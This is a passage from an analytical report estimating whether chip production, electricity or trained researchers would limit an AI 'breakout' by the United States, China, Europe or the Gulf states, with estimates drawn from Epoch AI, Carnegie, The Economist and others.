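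| Assumption | HBM wafers a month, end of 2030 | Increase since end of 2026 | Huawei's 2030 output (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's optimistic scenario | 600,000 | 18-fold | 12–18 |
| 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, 30% for HBM | 420,000 | 13-fold | 8–13 |
| Growth continues at 1.8-fold a year | 365,000 | 11-fold | 7–11 |
| CXMT's HBM capacity grows tenfold | 330,000 | 10-fold | 7–10 |

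The second row uses another published estimate of China's DRAM capacity. The last row uses the growth that Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT and assumes that XMC still makes a tenth as much as CXMT. About 9 million H100e is therefore a better central figure than 15 million.

Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that Huawei's chips keep doubling in speed with each generation. Epoch AI models the 2030 chip, the Ascend 980, as eight times as fast as the Ascend 950, or about 4 H100e, with 384 gigabytes of memory. It calls both specifications highly uncertain because Huawei hasn't published any. If the chip is half as fast with the same memory, Huawei's output in H100e halves.

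Most of that extra speed would have to come from more silicon, since transistors will hardly get denser. An Ascend 950 uses two 400 mm² dies to provide half an H100e. If transistors became 20% denser and nothing else improved, 12–18 million H100e would need 90,000–135,000 logic wafers a month at SMIC's estimated 26% yield, compared with about 5,000 for the Ascend 950s of 2026. A 50% yield would reduce the requirement to 48,000–71,000. Better chip designs could lower it further, but logic could easily become scarcer than memory by 2030.

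Other forecasts differ mainly in their assessments of China's toolmakers. American Affairs (2026) argues that an "era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment has begun and expects a dramatic effect on the world market by the end of the decade. If so, China might exceed the table's central rows. The Council on Foreign Relations is more sceptical, arguing that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. The two views are compatible, because China could produce ten times as many chips as it does now and still fall further behind Nvidia in absolute terms.

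The 2030 scenario also doesn't forecast production under an embargo. Chinese plants still buy many tools abroad, including most of the equipment for bonding stacked dies, and a full embargo would stop those purchases. A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said that most Chinese production lines used ASML or Nikon lithography machines.

Over five years, China's limiting input depends on whether it can keep expanding chip production under an embargo. Suppose the breakout begins in January 2027, with 4.5 million H100e installed. If no chips fail, they provide 22.5 million H100e-years by the end of 2031. If the embargo stops Huawei's output from growing beyond 1 million H100e a year, its new chips add only about 10 million H100e-years. If output instead reaches 3 million H100e in 2029 and 9 million in both 2030 and 2031, the new chips add about 31 million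 H100e-years, and fabrication plants matter more than the original stock.

### Europe's control of lithography

European governments could halt ASML's shipments of new machines within weeks or months, but machines that a rival has already installed would keep working. The halt would not reduce the computing power available for a breakout until perhaps 18 months later, when the blocked machines would have been installed and their first wafers made into accelerators. Refusing spare parts and repairs would work sooner, because plants need them continually, but it would also anger every other government whose companies use the machines.

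Europe shares control of ASML with the United States. The company makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, so the United States could halt production in response. Washington also negotiated the existing controls on China with its allies. Europe has already used most of its power over EUV against China, though it could still refuse to provide DUV machines and servicing.

Europe's current chip plans would not give it accelerators of its own. The European Chips Act of 2023 aims for a fifth of world chip production by 2030, counting ordinary chips for cars and industry as well as advanced ones. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make 28- and 16-nanometre chips, mainly for European industrial customers, and has only one planned phase. Intel cancelled its advanced plant in Magdeburg in 2025. Even if TSMC agreed to build an advanced plant in Europe, reaching volume production would probably take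 about five years, judging by its record in Arizona, and the chips would still need foreign memory and packaging.

Lithography is most useful to a European breakout as a bargaining tool. Taiwan and South Korea need ASML's machines to expand their own chip production, so Europe could offer continued deliveries in return for accelerators and memory. That might keep foreign chips coming during a breakout, which would help far more within five years than any plant Europe could build.

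The Gulf states have no comparable bargaining tool and no firm plans for an advanced plant. Patel and his colleagues describe reported talks in 2025 about a TSMC plant in the United Arab Emirates. The talks reportedly collapsed because Washington wanted sovereign control over the site and worried that technology would leak. TSMC's chief executive then said the company had no plans to build in the Middle East. Money alone would not quickly solve the shortage of trained engineers and local suppliers, especially since TSMC needs the same Taiwanese specialists in Arizona.

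### When could a plant begun on the first day matter?

A large accelerator plant begun on the day of a breakout is unlikely to matter within two years. Even in Taiwan, a new plant takes about 20 months to start its first wafers, and turning a wafer into working accelerators takes another six to eight months. An American crash programme might produce its first accelerators after about three years if it nearly matched Taiwanese construction speed, but four to five years is more realistic.

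By the end of year five, a new American plant would have added very little computing compared with the existing stock. Suppose it processes 20,000 wafers a month, enough for about 8 million H100e a year if half of the dies work. If its accelerators start entering service at the end of year four, they provide 4 million H100e-years of computing by the end of year five, while the 33 million H100e already installed provide 165 million. By the end of year ten, the plant's chips have provided 144 million and the original stock at most 330 million.

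A plant of the same size would matter sooner in China. With SMIC's process and a 26% yield, it could supply about 2.2 million H100e a year if there were enough memory. If its accelerators enter service after three years, they would add a fifth as much computation as the installed chips by year five, and more than the installed chips by year ten.

The table gives the earliest of the four horizons at which such a plant could add at least a tenth as much computation as the state's installed chips provide. China can't buy EUV machines even now, so in its case open trade means that it can still buy DUV machines and other tools.

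| State | Open trade | Embargo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ten years | Ten years, if it replaces foreign tools, memory and packaging |
| China | Five years | Five years with stockpiled tools, otherwise ten |
| Europe | Ten years | Ten years at best |
| Gulf | Ten years at best | Probably none |

A government that wants more chips within five years should therefore start building plants before it breaks out. It can do so openly, because a chip plant is an ordinary commercial project and building one would not reveal how the government intends to use the chips.

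## When does electricity become the limit?

Electricity can run short long before a new chip plant opens. A state that receives chips every month must add buildings, generators and grid connections at the same pace. Electricity runs short sooner if the chips use more of it, and Huawei's hardware uses at least twice as much as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing.

### Watts per H100e

Chip specifications support the figure of about 1,100 watts per H100e from OpenAI's data centres. The B200 uses 440 watts per H100e, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power. Together these imply a total of 1,100 watts, with the rest going to other server parts, networks and cooling. The world average was higher, at about 1,500 watts (about 30 gigawatts for 20 million H100e), because many chips were older.

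Huawei's Horinger site has 170 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI, or 2,100 watts for each of its 81,000 H100e. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), assumes that cooling and other overheads add 15% at an American site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives typical costs of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which implies that overheads add nearly 50%. With overheads included, Horinger therefore needs between 2,400 and 3,100 watts per H100e.

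A 90-day training run on all of Horinger's chips would use 420–540 gigawatt-hours. Recent Nvidia hardware with the same total H100e would use about 190 gigawatt-hours, if both achieved the same share of their rated speed.

Huawei's next chips may need even more power per H100e. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger, due in February 2028, to add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, or about 3,600 watts per H100e before cooling. The building will use Ascend 950 chips, which compare less badly when generating text because their memory is faster.

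| Hardware | Watts per H100e, with cooling | 1 million H100e | 10 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Nvidia systems | 1,100 | 1.1 GW | 11 GW |
| World average, end of 2025 | 1,500 | 1.5 GW | 15 GW |
| Huawei at Horinger, 2026 | 2,400–3,100 | 2.4–3.1 GW | 24–31 GW |
| Huawei at Horinger, new building | 4,200–5,400 | 4.2–5.4 GW | 42–54 GW |

These figures fall over time for a state that can buy the newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten, which implies a similar annual gain in computing power per watt. If this continued for five years, 10 million new H100e would need about 2 gigawatts instead of 11, but an embargoed state would miss most of this gain.

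### How xAI opened a data centre in four months

xAI built Colossus 1, its first large data centre, in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It had heard that the job would take 24 months, according to a report by the investment firm BOND. The site opened with about 100,000 H100e and had doubled in size by February 2025, less than six months later, in Epoch AI's records.

xAI saved most of the time by not constructing a building. It moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory. For sites built from nothing, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network takes 150 days after the roof is finished. So xAI's 122 days were only slightly faster than a normal fit-out.

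xAI also didn't wait for the grid. It rented mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this approach too unusual to be representative of other projects. A government attempting a breakout could waive the permits, but it would still need vacant factories and spare generators.

Larger sites take longer. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers*, an article about Epoch AI's database, reports that gigawatt-scale projects take between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first 147 megawatts after 13 months, with gas turbines providing part of the supply.

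How fast a data center is built seems to depend more on construction methods than on which company is building it. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* tracked 138 projects and found that Meta completed the fastest one, but that its 11 projects overall were slower than the industry average.

China doesn't appear to build faster. Huawei's buildings in Horinger took about two years to go from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu. So China's easier access to electricity may save less time than its reputation suggests, though two sites are a small sample.

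### Lead times for power

In the United States, the source of power can change a project's schedule by about a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined 20 sites and found that those with their own generators took an average of 13 months to begin operating, while those relying on the grid took 25. They raised the estimates for future projects to 18 and 30 months because queues are growing and Epoch AI's data may overrepresent unusually fast sites.

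Small gas turbines are the most common way to get power sooner. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives 18–24 months from order to operation for small turbines and 36–48 months for large combined-cycle plants, which use less fuel. Fuel cells take only three to four months but cost much more.

Nobody has tried off-grid solar power with batteries at the scale of a gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI describes a proposal that would take about two years and include some gas for backup. Solar panels produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so a constant gigawatt would need around 5 gigawatts of panels. They would cover 150 square kilometres, two and a half times the area of Manhattan.

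New nuclear plants can't be ready in time for the shorter horizons. In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics considers new reactors feasible in five to ten years and expects gas turbines and engines to dominate until then.

| Input | Typical lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building, US | 18–24 months | Lovely |
| Fuel cells | 3–4 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
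| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection, US | 1–3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large transformer, North America | Over 2 years, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large gas plant | 3–4 years | Epoch AI |
| Nuclear plant | 5–10 years | National Center for Energy Analytics |

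The building time comes from *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026), which also cites an average American wait for power of four years. That is longer than the one to three years in the table, probably because the sources count different projects and start measuring at different points. Either way, a state that starts from nothing on the first day of a breakout could add little power within six months, but within two years it could finish a first round of buildings with small turbines.

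### What the four could spare

China has added far more generating capacity than the United States. The Tech Trenches blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025 and the American grid added 53 gigawatts of generation and storage. Delaware Valley Journal quotes an analyst who put China's 2024 additions at 429 gigawatts, including 54 gigawatts of coal and gas.

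Rated capacity exaggerates the difference, because solar and wind plants run well below their maximum most of the time. If the one-fifth ratio applies to both, China's 2025 additions would supply about 87 gigawatts on average. The American additions would supply perhaps 10–15 gigawatts if most of them were solar, wind and batteries.

The United States needs more than that for AI alone. Its stock of chips grew by about 19 million H100e between the end of 2025 and November 2026. At 800–1,100 watts per H100e, the added chips would need 15–21 gigawatts. The whole stock of 33 million H100e would need around 36 gigawatts if every chip were running. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecast that American AI data centres would need only 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027.

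Much of the growth can come from capacity that already exists. Utilities build enough power plants for the hottest afternoons, so many plants are idle the rest of the time. A data centre can use this spare power if it cuts its consumption during the peaks. A Duke University study estimated that American grids could take about 76 gigawatts of new data centres if those data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, and 126 gigawatts if they cut it by 1%. The International Energy Agency is more cautious, estimating that the United States and the European Union together have room for 110 gigawatts if data centres reduce their demand 1% of the time.

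Spare power isn't always where a data centre needs it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* describes how grid operators have to run expensive local plants when there are too few cables to bring in cheaper electricity. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that an advisory board to the US energy secretary gave a similar warning. Flexible data centres reduce the strain on the grid, but they still need power that is available at all hours.

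Europe's main difficulty is connecting new sites to the grid. It added nearly 60 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, which produces about 12 gigawatts on average, while its present AI chips need only 2–3.5 gigawatts. But data centres wait up to seven years for a connection in Germany, five to seven in Britain and up to ten in the Netherlands, according to figures collected by the International Energy Agency and local reporters. On-site generators shorten the wait. Averaging projects with and without them, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 42 months from approval to first operation in Germany and 34 in Britain.

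They give 24 months for the United States and 22 for the United Arab Emirates, where officials can order state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. A war could remove the Emirati advantage. In their scenarios, the 2026 conflict with Iran delays construction there by six months if it is short and a year if it is long.

Electricity could limit Europe and the Gulf within two years of a breakout if they suddenly imported millions of chips. Recent Nvidia hardware equivalent to one million H100s needs 1.1 gigawatts, about 2% of France's average generation. Hardware equivalent to ten million H100s would need almost a fifth of France's average generation.

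### Does power already limit the United States?

Many American analysts think electricity does become the limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) describes Virginia's power supply as severely constrained and finds that developers are looking for states where they can connect sooner. Fortune (2025) reports Goldman Sachs's warning that power shortages could choke the AI industry's growth. An industry report cited by Lovely identifies power delivery, rather than construction, as the bottleneck.

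Epoch AI disagrees and expects power shortages to delay American projects by months, not years, mainly because companies will pay to get around them. Chips in a leading data centre cost roughly ten times as much as its power, so even tripling the price of electricity would leave power much cheaper than chips. The Carnegie model supports this. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling the price of electricity.

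Companies are paying for their own power generation. xAI installed about 460 megawatts of gas turbines at Colossus and bought a gas plant overseas to dismantle and ship to the United States. The research firm Cleanview found that developers expect to generate power on site at about 30% of planned American data centres.

But a company that pays more for a turbine may only be taking another company's place in the queue. Money speeds up the whole country's expansion only if manufacturers also make more turbines or sell fewer to other users. GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, has sold everything it can make through 2028. Data centres could outbid some other users, since the company said in 2025 that only a small portion of its orders were for data centres. Manufacturers are also expanding, and GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030,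 but Americans have recently accounted for only 20–40% of their sales.

A rough calculation shows how long these sources could last. Suppose the American chip stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year under open trade, while chips become 40% more efficient. Power demand then grows about 1.8-fold a year from 36 gigawatts. If the country can find *E* more gigawatts, they run out after

t = ln((36 + E)/36) / ln 1.8 years.

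| Extra power available | Gigawatts | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Spare grid capacity, cutting consumption by 0.25% | 76 | 1.9 |
| Spare grid capacity, cutting consumption by 1% | 126 | 2.6 |
| Spare capacity plus new gas and solar | 132–214 | 2.6–3.3 |

The last row assumes that the United States gets 20–40% of those 200 gigawatts of turbines and can rely on 80% of their capacity, and that it adds solar power at the 2024 rate for three years. This estimate is generous because homes and factories will use some of the same power. If chip production grew only as fast as Epoch AI forecasts for Nvidia, the dates would be less than a year later.

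Both views can therefore be right at different horizons. Power already delays some American projects, but chip supply seems to limit the national total for now, as TSMC's chief executive also says. Electricity could become the limiting input after two to three and a half years. Epoch AI is more optimistic mainly because it assumes American AI will need about 100 gigawatts by 2030, whereas at recent growth rates demand would reach about 220 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

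If Taiwan and South Korea embargoed the United States, electricity would no longer be the limit, because the country would add so few chips that its existing power supply would be enough.

### Why China's electricity doesn't help yet

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. Its 4.5 million H100e need only about 7–14 gigawatts, or around 1% of the electricity it generates. Fortune reports that visitors to China's AI hubs found that people took the energy supply for granted. At Horinger, around a quarter of the rack space is reportedly empty, which could reflect a shortage of chips, though data centres often keep some spare room.

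Plentiful electricity lets China use chips that another country might reject as wasteful. This makes older manufacturing processes more useful, but running these chips uses up much of China's electricity advantage. China generates nearly 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States, and Horinger needs 2.2–2.8 times as much power per H100e as recent Nvidia systems. If both countries gave AI the same share of their electricity, China could run about as many H100e on systems like Horinger as the United States could on recent Nvidia systems.

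China's greater advantage is how quickly it can add power, but it would have to make many more chips to benefit. The 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies will make in 2026 need 3–6 gigawatts, about a tenth or less of the coal and gas capacity that China added in 2024. At Horinger's efficiency, China would have to make 17–23 million H100e a year to use all of that capacity. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes only 12–18 million in 2030.

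A power shortage in the United States wouldn't by itself put China ahead by then. Suppose power for American AI stopped growing at 200 gigawatts around 2029. At the assumed rate of improvement, American chips would need about 400 watts per H100e, so the United States could still run about 500 million H100e. China would have to make far more chips, and much more efficient ones, before its larger grid could close that gap.

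China's electricity therefore seems unlikely to give it an advantage within five years, but it could within ten. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* similarly gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it might master EUV lithography as American power shortages grow worse. If China could make chips as efficient as American ones in similar numbers, its ability to add tens of gigawatts a year could decide which country grew faster.

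### Taking power from other users

A government could delay the power limit by rationing electricity. Air conditioning uses about 12% of American electricity and lighting about 8%, according to Epoch AI. Taking 10% of national generation from households and businesses would free around 60 gigawatts, enough for 55 million H100e at 1,100 watts each.

If chips kept arriving at the recent rate, adding the 60 gigawatts from rationing to the smaller estimate of spare grid capacity would delay the limit by only about nine months, from 1.9 years to 2.7. Rationing would help much more in a country whose chip stock was growing slowly, but such a country would probably have enough power anyway.

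Ordinary data centres would be an easier place to start, because they already have power connections and backup generators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that data centres of all kinds used 184–231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and about 140 in China. That is an average of 21–26 gigawatts in the United States and 16 in China, and China's 16 gigawatts could power all the AI chips it now has. Converting the buildings would take work, because a conventional rack uses about 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100 and therefore needs liquid cooling.

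Power saved in millions of homes also has to reach the data centres. Without new lines and transformers, a government would have to spread its chips over many sites or put them in factories that already have large grid connections. The US Defense Production Act lets the government give chosen customers priority for scarce parts, which could shorten the wait for transformers and turbines. Officials in the Emirates can already direct the utilities in this way.

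Rationing electricity suits an open breakout much better than a secret one. Foreign governments would notice power cuts across a country, and satellites can photograph the large cooling systems that AI data centres need outdoors. A state that wanted to hide its plans would have to build up spare power beforehand under a commercial pretext, as it could with chip plants.

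## When do trained researchers become the limit?

A state with enough chips and electricity still needs researchers who can use them to build a better model. Training researchers at home can take longer than building a data centre, though a company or government can sometimes hire them from abroad within months.

### Who a breakout needs, and how long they take to train

Very few people have run the training of a frontier model. Nobody publishes a count, but author lists allow a rough estimate. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, found that the seven main papers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 356 authors, only 31 of whom worked on all seven. If a dozen developers near the frontier each have a core team of that size, the world has a few hundred such people.

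AI researchers learn mostly by taking part in large training runs, so a state without many chips can hardly train them at home. Hiring them from abroad is faster. Yang Zhilin returned to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Moonshot released Kimi K3 three years later. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

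Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the pool is much larger and guesses that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could do this kind of work (Fortune, 2025). Rivals were offering enormous pay to a few top engineers at the time, so he had a reason to play down their importance. His guess is also about ability rather than experience, so a state could draw on that larger pool if it had five years but not if it had only six months.

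Most AI researchers have never worked on a frontier model, but they can improve algorithms, run experiments and learn the rest from experienced colleagues. Engineers who build chip plants and data centres are a separate workforce. A shortage of them delayed TSMC's plant in Arizona. Even a few experienced people from abroad can help considerably, as they did with China's EUV prototype.

The table gives rough training times, based on the usual length of degrees and apprenticeships.

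| Specialists | Training at home | Hiring from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| People who have run frontier training | 2–3 years in an experienced team, after a degree | Months |
| AI researchers | 4–6 years for a doctorate | Months to a year |
| Chip-plant engineers | Several years on a working production line | Months, if their governments allow it |
| Data-centre electricians | 4–5 years for an American apprenticeship | Months |

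Universities can expand a great deal in less than a decade. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, which uses the profiles of authors at top conferences, finds that yearly cohorts of researchers grew 7.9-fold between 2015 and 2023. But a student who takes up a new doctoral place on the first day of a breakout will not be a trained researcher until about year five.

### Where researchers work and where they studied

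The latest large count of AI researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. In it, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI research, and recorded where each worked and had earned a first degree. The detailed figures come from a Korean newspaper article, Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* (2026).

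The Economist counted the lead authors of papers at the same conference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts more broadly, including anyone whose published research, data or models identify them as an AI author or inventor, but its data exclude China.

| Place | Share of authors working there (Carnegie Endowment) | Share with a first degree from there (Carnegie Endowment) | Lead authors working there (The Economist) | Authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) |
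|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.2% | 13.3% | 1,810 | 220,520 |
| China | 40.6% | 57.4% | 2,152 | No data |
| Europe, including Britain | 9.9% | 6.4% without Britain | About 910 | About 165,000 in ten countries |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No figure | No figure | 38 | 6,520 |

In Carnegie's data for 2022, the United States led by where authors worked, with 46% to China's 27%, while China led by where they earned their first degrees, with 46% to America's 20%. By 2025 China led on both measures, with 1.2 times as many authors as the United States by place of work and 4.3 times as many by place of first degree.

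Migration explains the difference. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, 97% of the authors working in China earned their first degree there, compared with 34% of those working in the United States.

The study has two main weaknesses. It covers only authors whose education and jobs appear in structured online profiles, and the 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so some of the change may come from the method. The order of the two leaders seems sound, because The Economist also put China ahead, by 37% to 32%. Europe's share is less certain, because The Economist's country figures add up to about 16% of lead authors, well above Carnegie's 10% of all authors.

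The conference also gives a distorted picture. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at companies that publish little. If one in six top researchers in the United States didn't publish and all those in China did, China's lead by place of work would disappear. But China may have moved further ahead since then. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that about 32% of the papers at a later AI conference came from the United States and more than half from China, including Hong Kong.

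Total headcounts are almost useless for comparing countries unless a single study counts every country's researchers in the same way. Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off* cites 30,000 AI researchers in China, 20,000 in the European Union and 10,000 in the United States. The data company Digital Science derived these figures from publications. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes another report that puts China's total at 52,000. CSET counted about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States in March 2026, more than fifty times Digital Science's figure, because it included everyone who designs, trains, adapts or deploys AI systems.

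### Which states would run short of people first?

Dividing each state's chips by its number of researchers gives a rough answer. The table uses chip stocks from November 2026 and The Economist's count of lead authors. These authors are only a small sample of each workforce, so the ratios are useful only for comparing places.

| Place | Chips (million H100e) | H100e per lead author |
|---|---|---|
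| United States | 33 | 18,000 |
| China | 4.5 | 2,100 |
| Europe | 1.4–2.3 | 1,500–2,500 |
| Gulf | Below 0.5 | Below 13,000 |

The United States has nearly nine times as many chips per published researcher as China. Counting unpublished staff at American companies would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. A shortage of people is therefore more likely to hold back the United States, while China and Europe would gain more from extra chips.

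Europe's record supports this. Europe has about three quarters as many AI authors and inventors as the United States, yet Stanford HAI credits it with only two notable AI models in 2025, compared with 50 for the United States and 30 for China. A shortage of money and large companies is probably part of the reason too, but Europe clearly doesn't lack trained people.

The Gulf could soon have the worst shortage of trained researchers. If the Abu Dhabi campus reached its planned 5 gigawatts with recent Nvidia hardware, it would hold about 4.5 million H100e, or 120,000 for each of the region's lead authors. American companies could bring their own staff to run it but would probably withdraw them in a breakout.

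The Emirates are adding AI professionals quickly from a small base. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reports that for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, 4.4 more AI professionals moved to the country than left it, compared with 1.22 for the United States. Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, took in more than 400 students in autumn 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Middle East’s Universities are Engineering a Talent Ecosystem*. TechRound reports that nearly 80% of its alumni work in the country's AI sector in their first year after graduating. If future cohorts are as large and the same share work there, the university would add about 320 people a year, equal to a tenth of the number of Emirati authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data.

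Senior researchers are harder to get. TechRound says the Gulf struggles to attract them even with pay packages above $1 million. Within five years the region could have plenty of junior researchers and still depend on foreigners to lead them.

### Why the horizon decides which count matters

For a six-month breakout, only the number of researchers already working in the state matters, because new graduates add to it gradually. Over ten years, the number of researchers educated in the state matters more, especially if migration stops.

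Suppose newcomers replace a tenth of the researchers each year. If migration continued as before, they would take jobs in each country in the same proportions as today's researchers, and China's lead by place of work would stay at 1.2 to 1. If new migration stopped, the newcomers would all work in the country where they earned their first degree.

| Horizon | Share of researchers who are newcomers | China's lead over the United States without new migration |
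|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5% | 1.25 to 1 |
| Two years | 19% | 1.45 to 1 |
| Five years | 41% | 1.85 to 1 |
| Ten years | 65% | 2.5 to 1 |

The early figures are probably too high, because foreign students already in the United States could fill many of the first vacancies. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of those who earn AI-related doctorates there are not citizens. But the field is growing, so newcomers could make up a larger share than the table assumes. The number of NeurIPS authors rose 2.7-fold between 2022 and 2025, though partly because the conference accepted more papers.

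Migration of AI talent to the United States may already be falling sharply. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Carnegie still shows a large American gain of 2,145 people, but it compares where people studied with where they work now, so it includes moves from many years ago. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* likewise warns that the data may not yet reflect recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts.

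### Would foreign researchers stay through a breakout?

This matters most to the United States. Carnegie's figures imply that about 1,250 of the 3,514 authors working there earned their first degree in China, slightly more than earned it in the United States.

In the past, most Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers who had undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities, worked in the United States, and had papers at NeurIPS 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked in the United States, ten had moved to Chinese employers, and three had gone elsewhere. Those who stayed did so despite visa restrictions, the pandemic, and a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which ended without a conviction.

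But this sample is small, and more recent groups seem more willing to leave. According to The Economist, 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. *China AI Atlas* finds that people tend to return seven to ten years later, so some of the 87 may still leave.

A breakout would also be a much greater shock than anything in those six years. If 13% of the Chinese-educated authors left, the United States would lose about 5% of its authors. If all of them left for China, it would lose 36%, and China would go from having 1.2 times as many authors as the United States to 2.4 times as many. The US government could cause some of this loss by excluding foreign citizens from a secret project. Some American researchers might also refuse to help break an international agreement.

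China risks losing far fewer researchers, because few foreigners work in its AI industry and the government can stop its own citizens from leaving. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need official approval even for short trips abroad. Such rules keep experienced people in the country but could persuade younger researchers to leave before the rules apply to them.

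The Gulf is the most exposed because other governments could order their citizens to stop working there. In October 2022, the United States similarly required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

### Can skilled people make up for scarce chips?

China is the best test of this because it has many researchers and few chips. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the technology competition is not mainly about chips or subsidies. It cites DeepSeek's 2025 model, which it says came from a team educated entirely in China.

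The Hoover Institution's figures make that claim look too strong, at least for DeepSeek as a whole. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers it could trace, 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, including ten of the 31 in the core team. The 80 with an American affiliation were the most cited group. The Economist's report that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree may still be true, because people can study or work abroad without earning a degree there. The Hoover study has no career data for 85 of the 356 authors, and an author list doesn't show how much each person contributed.

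In Capital Economics' *China will win the AI race*, economist Leah Fahy argues that efficient algorithms, good data and better system design could keep Chinese models competitive. She cites Google DeepMind research finding that smaller models trained on more data can outperform larger ones. But DeepMind published that research, so American developers can use it too. A method helps China catch up only if Americans don't have it or can't use it as effectively.

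Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. In June, The Economist suggested that the gap might be at its smallest in over a year (*China is having another AI moment*, 2026). The Institute for Progress attributes the size of the gap to distillation from stronger models, which it says halves the 13-month lag that China's disadvantage in training computation would otherwise cause.

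Half of 13 months is six or seven, almost exactly the measured lag. By these estimates, Chinese researchers get about as much from a given amount of computation as American researchers do, so superior skill doesn't seem to be making up for the missing chips. But the estimates are rough. If distillation were worth only three months, better research could account for another three. Distilling a model well also takes skill.

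A breakout would probably end both distillation and the exchange of published research. Without distillation, China's lag would be about 13 months by the same calculation. Each state would also have to find its own algorithmic improvements, so the effects of differences between their research communities would add up over time.

Suppose the researchers in one isolated state reduce the computation it needs threefold each year, while those in another reduce it 1.7-fold, which is half as much progress on a logarithmic scale. The first state's better researchers have the same effect as 1.3 times as many chips after six months, three times as many after two years, and nearly 16 times as many after five years. They would make up for the sevenfold American lead in chips after about 3.6 years.

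Nobody knows whether American and Chinese researchers would differ that much on their own, but their roughly equal performance so far suggests they wouldn't. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a state with few chips would struggle to keep up that rate. But a small or badly depleted workforce could easily become the limiting input between the two-year and five-year horizons. This is most likely in the Gulf, and possible in the United States if many foreign researchers left.

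### Are AI systems removing this limit?

If AI systems can do research, a state with enough chips needs fewer people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is weak evidence about research as a whole, because people may still choose the experiments, specify the code and check it.

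Anthropic published a broader measure in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

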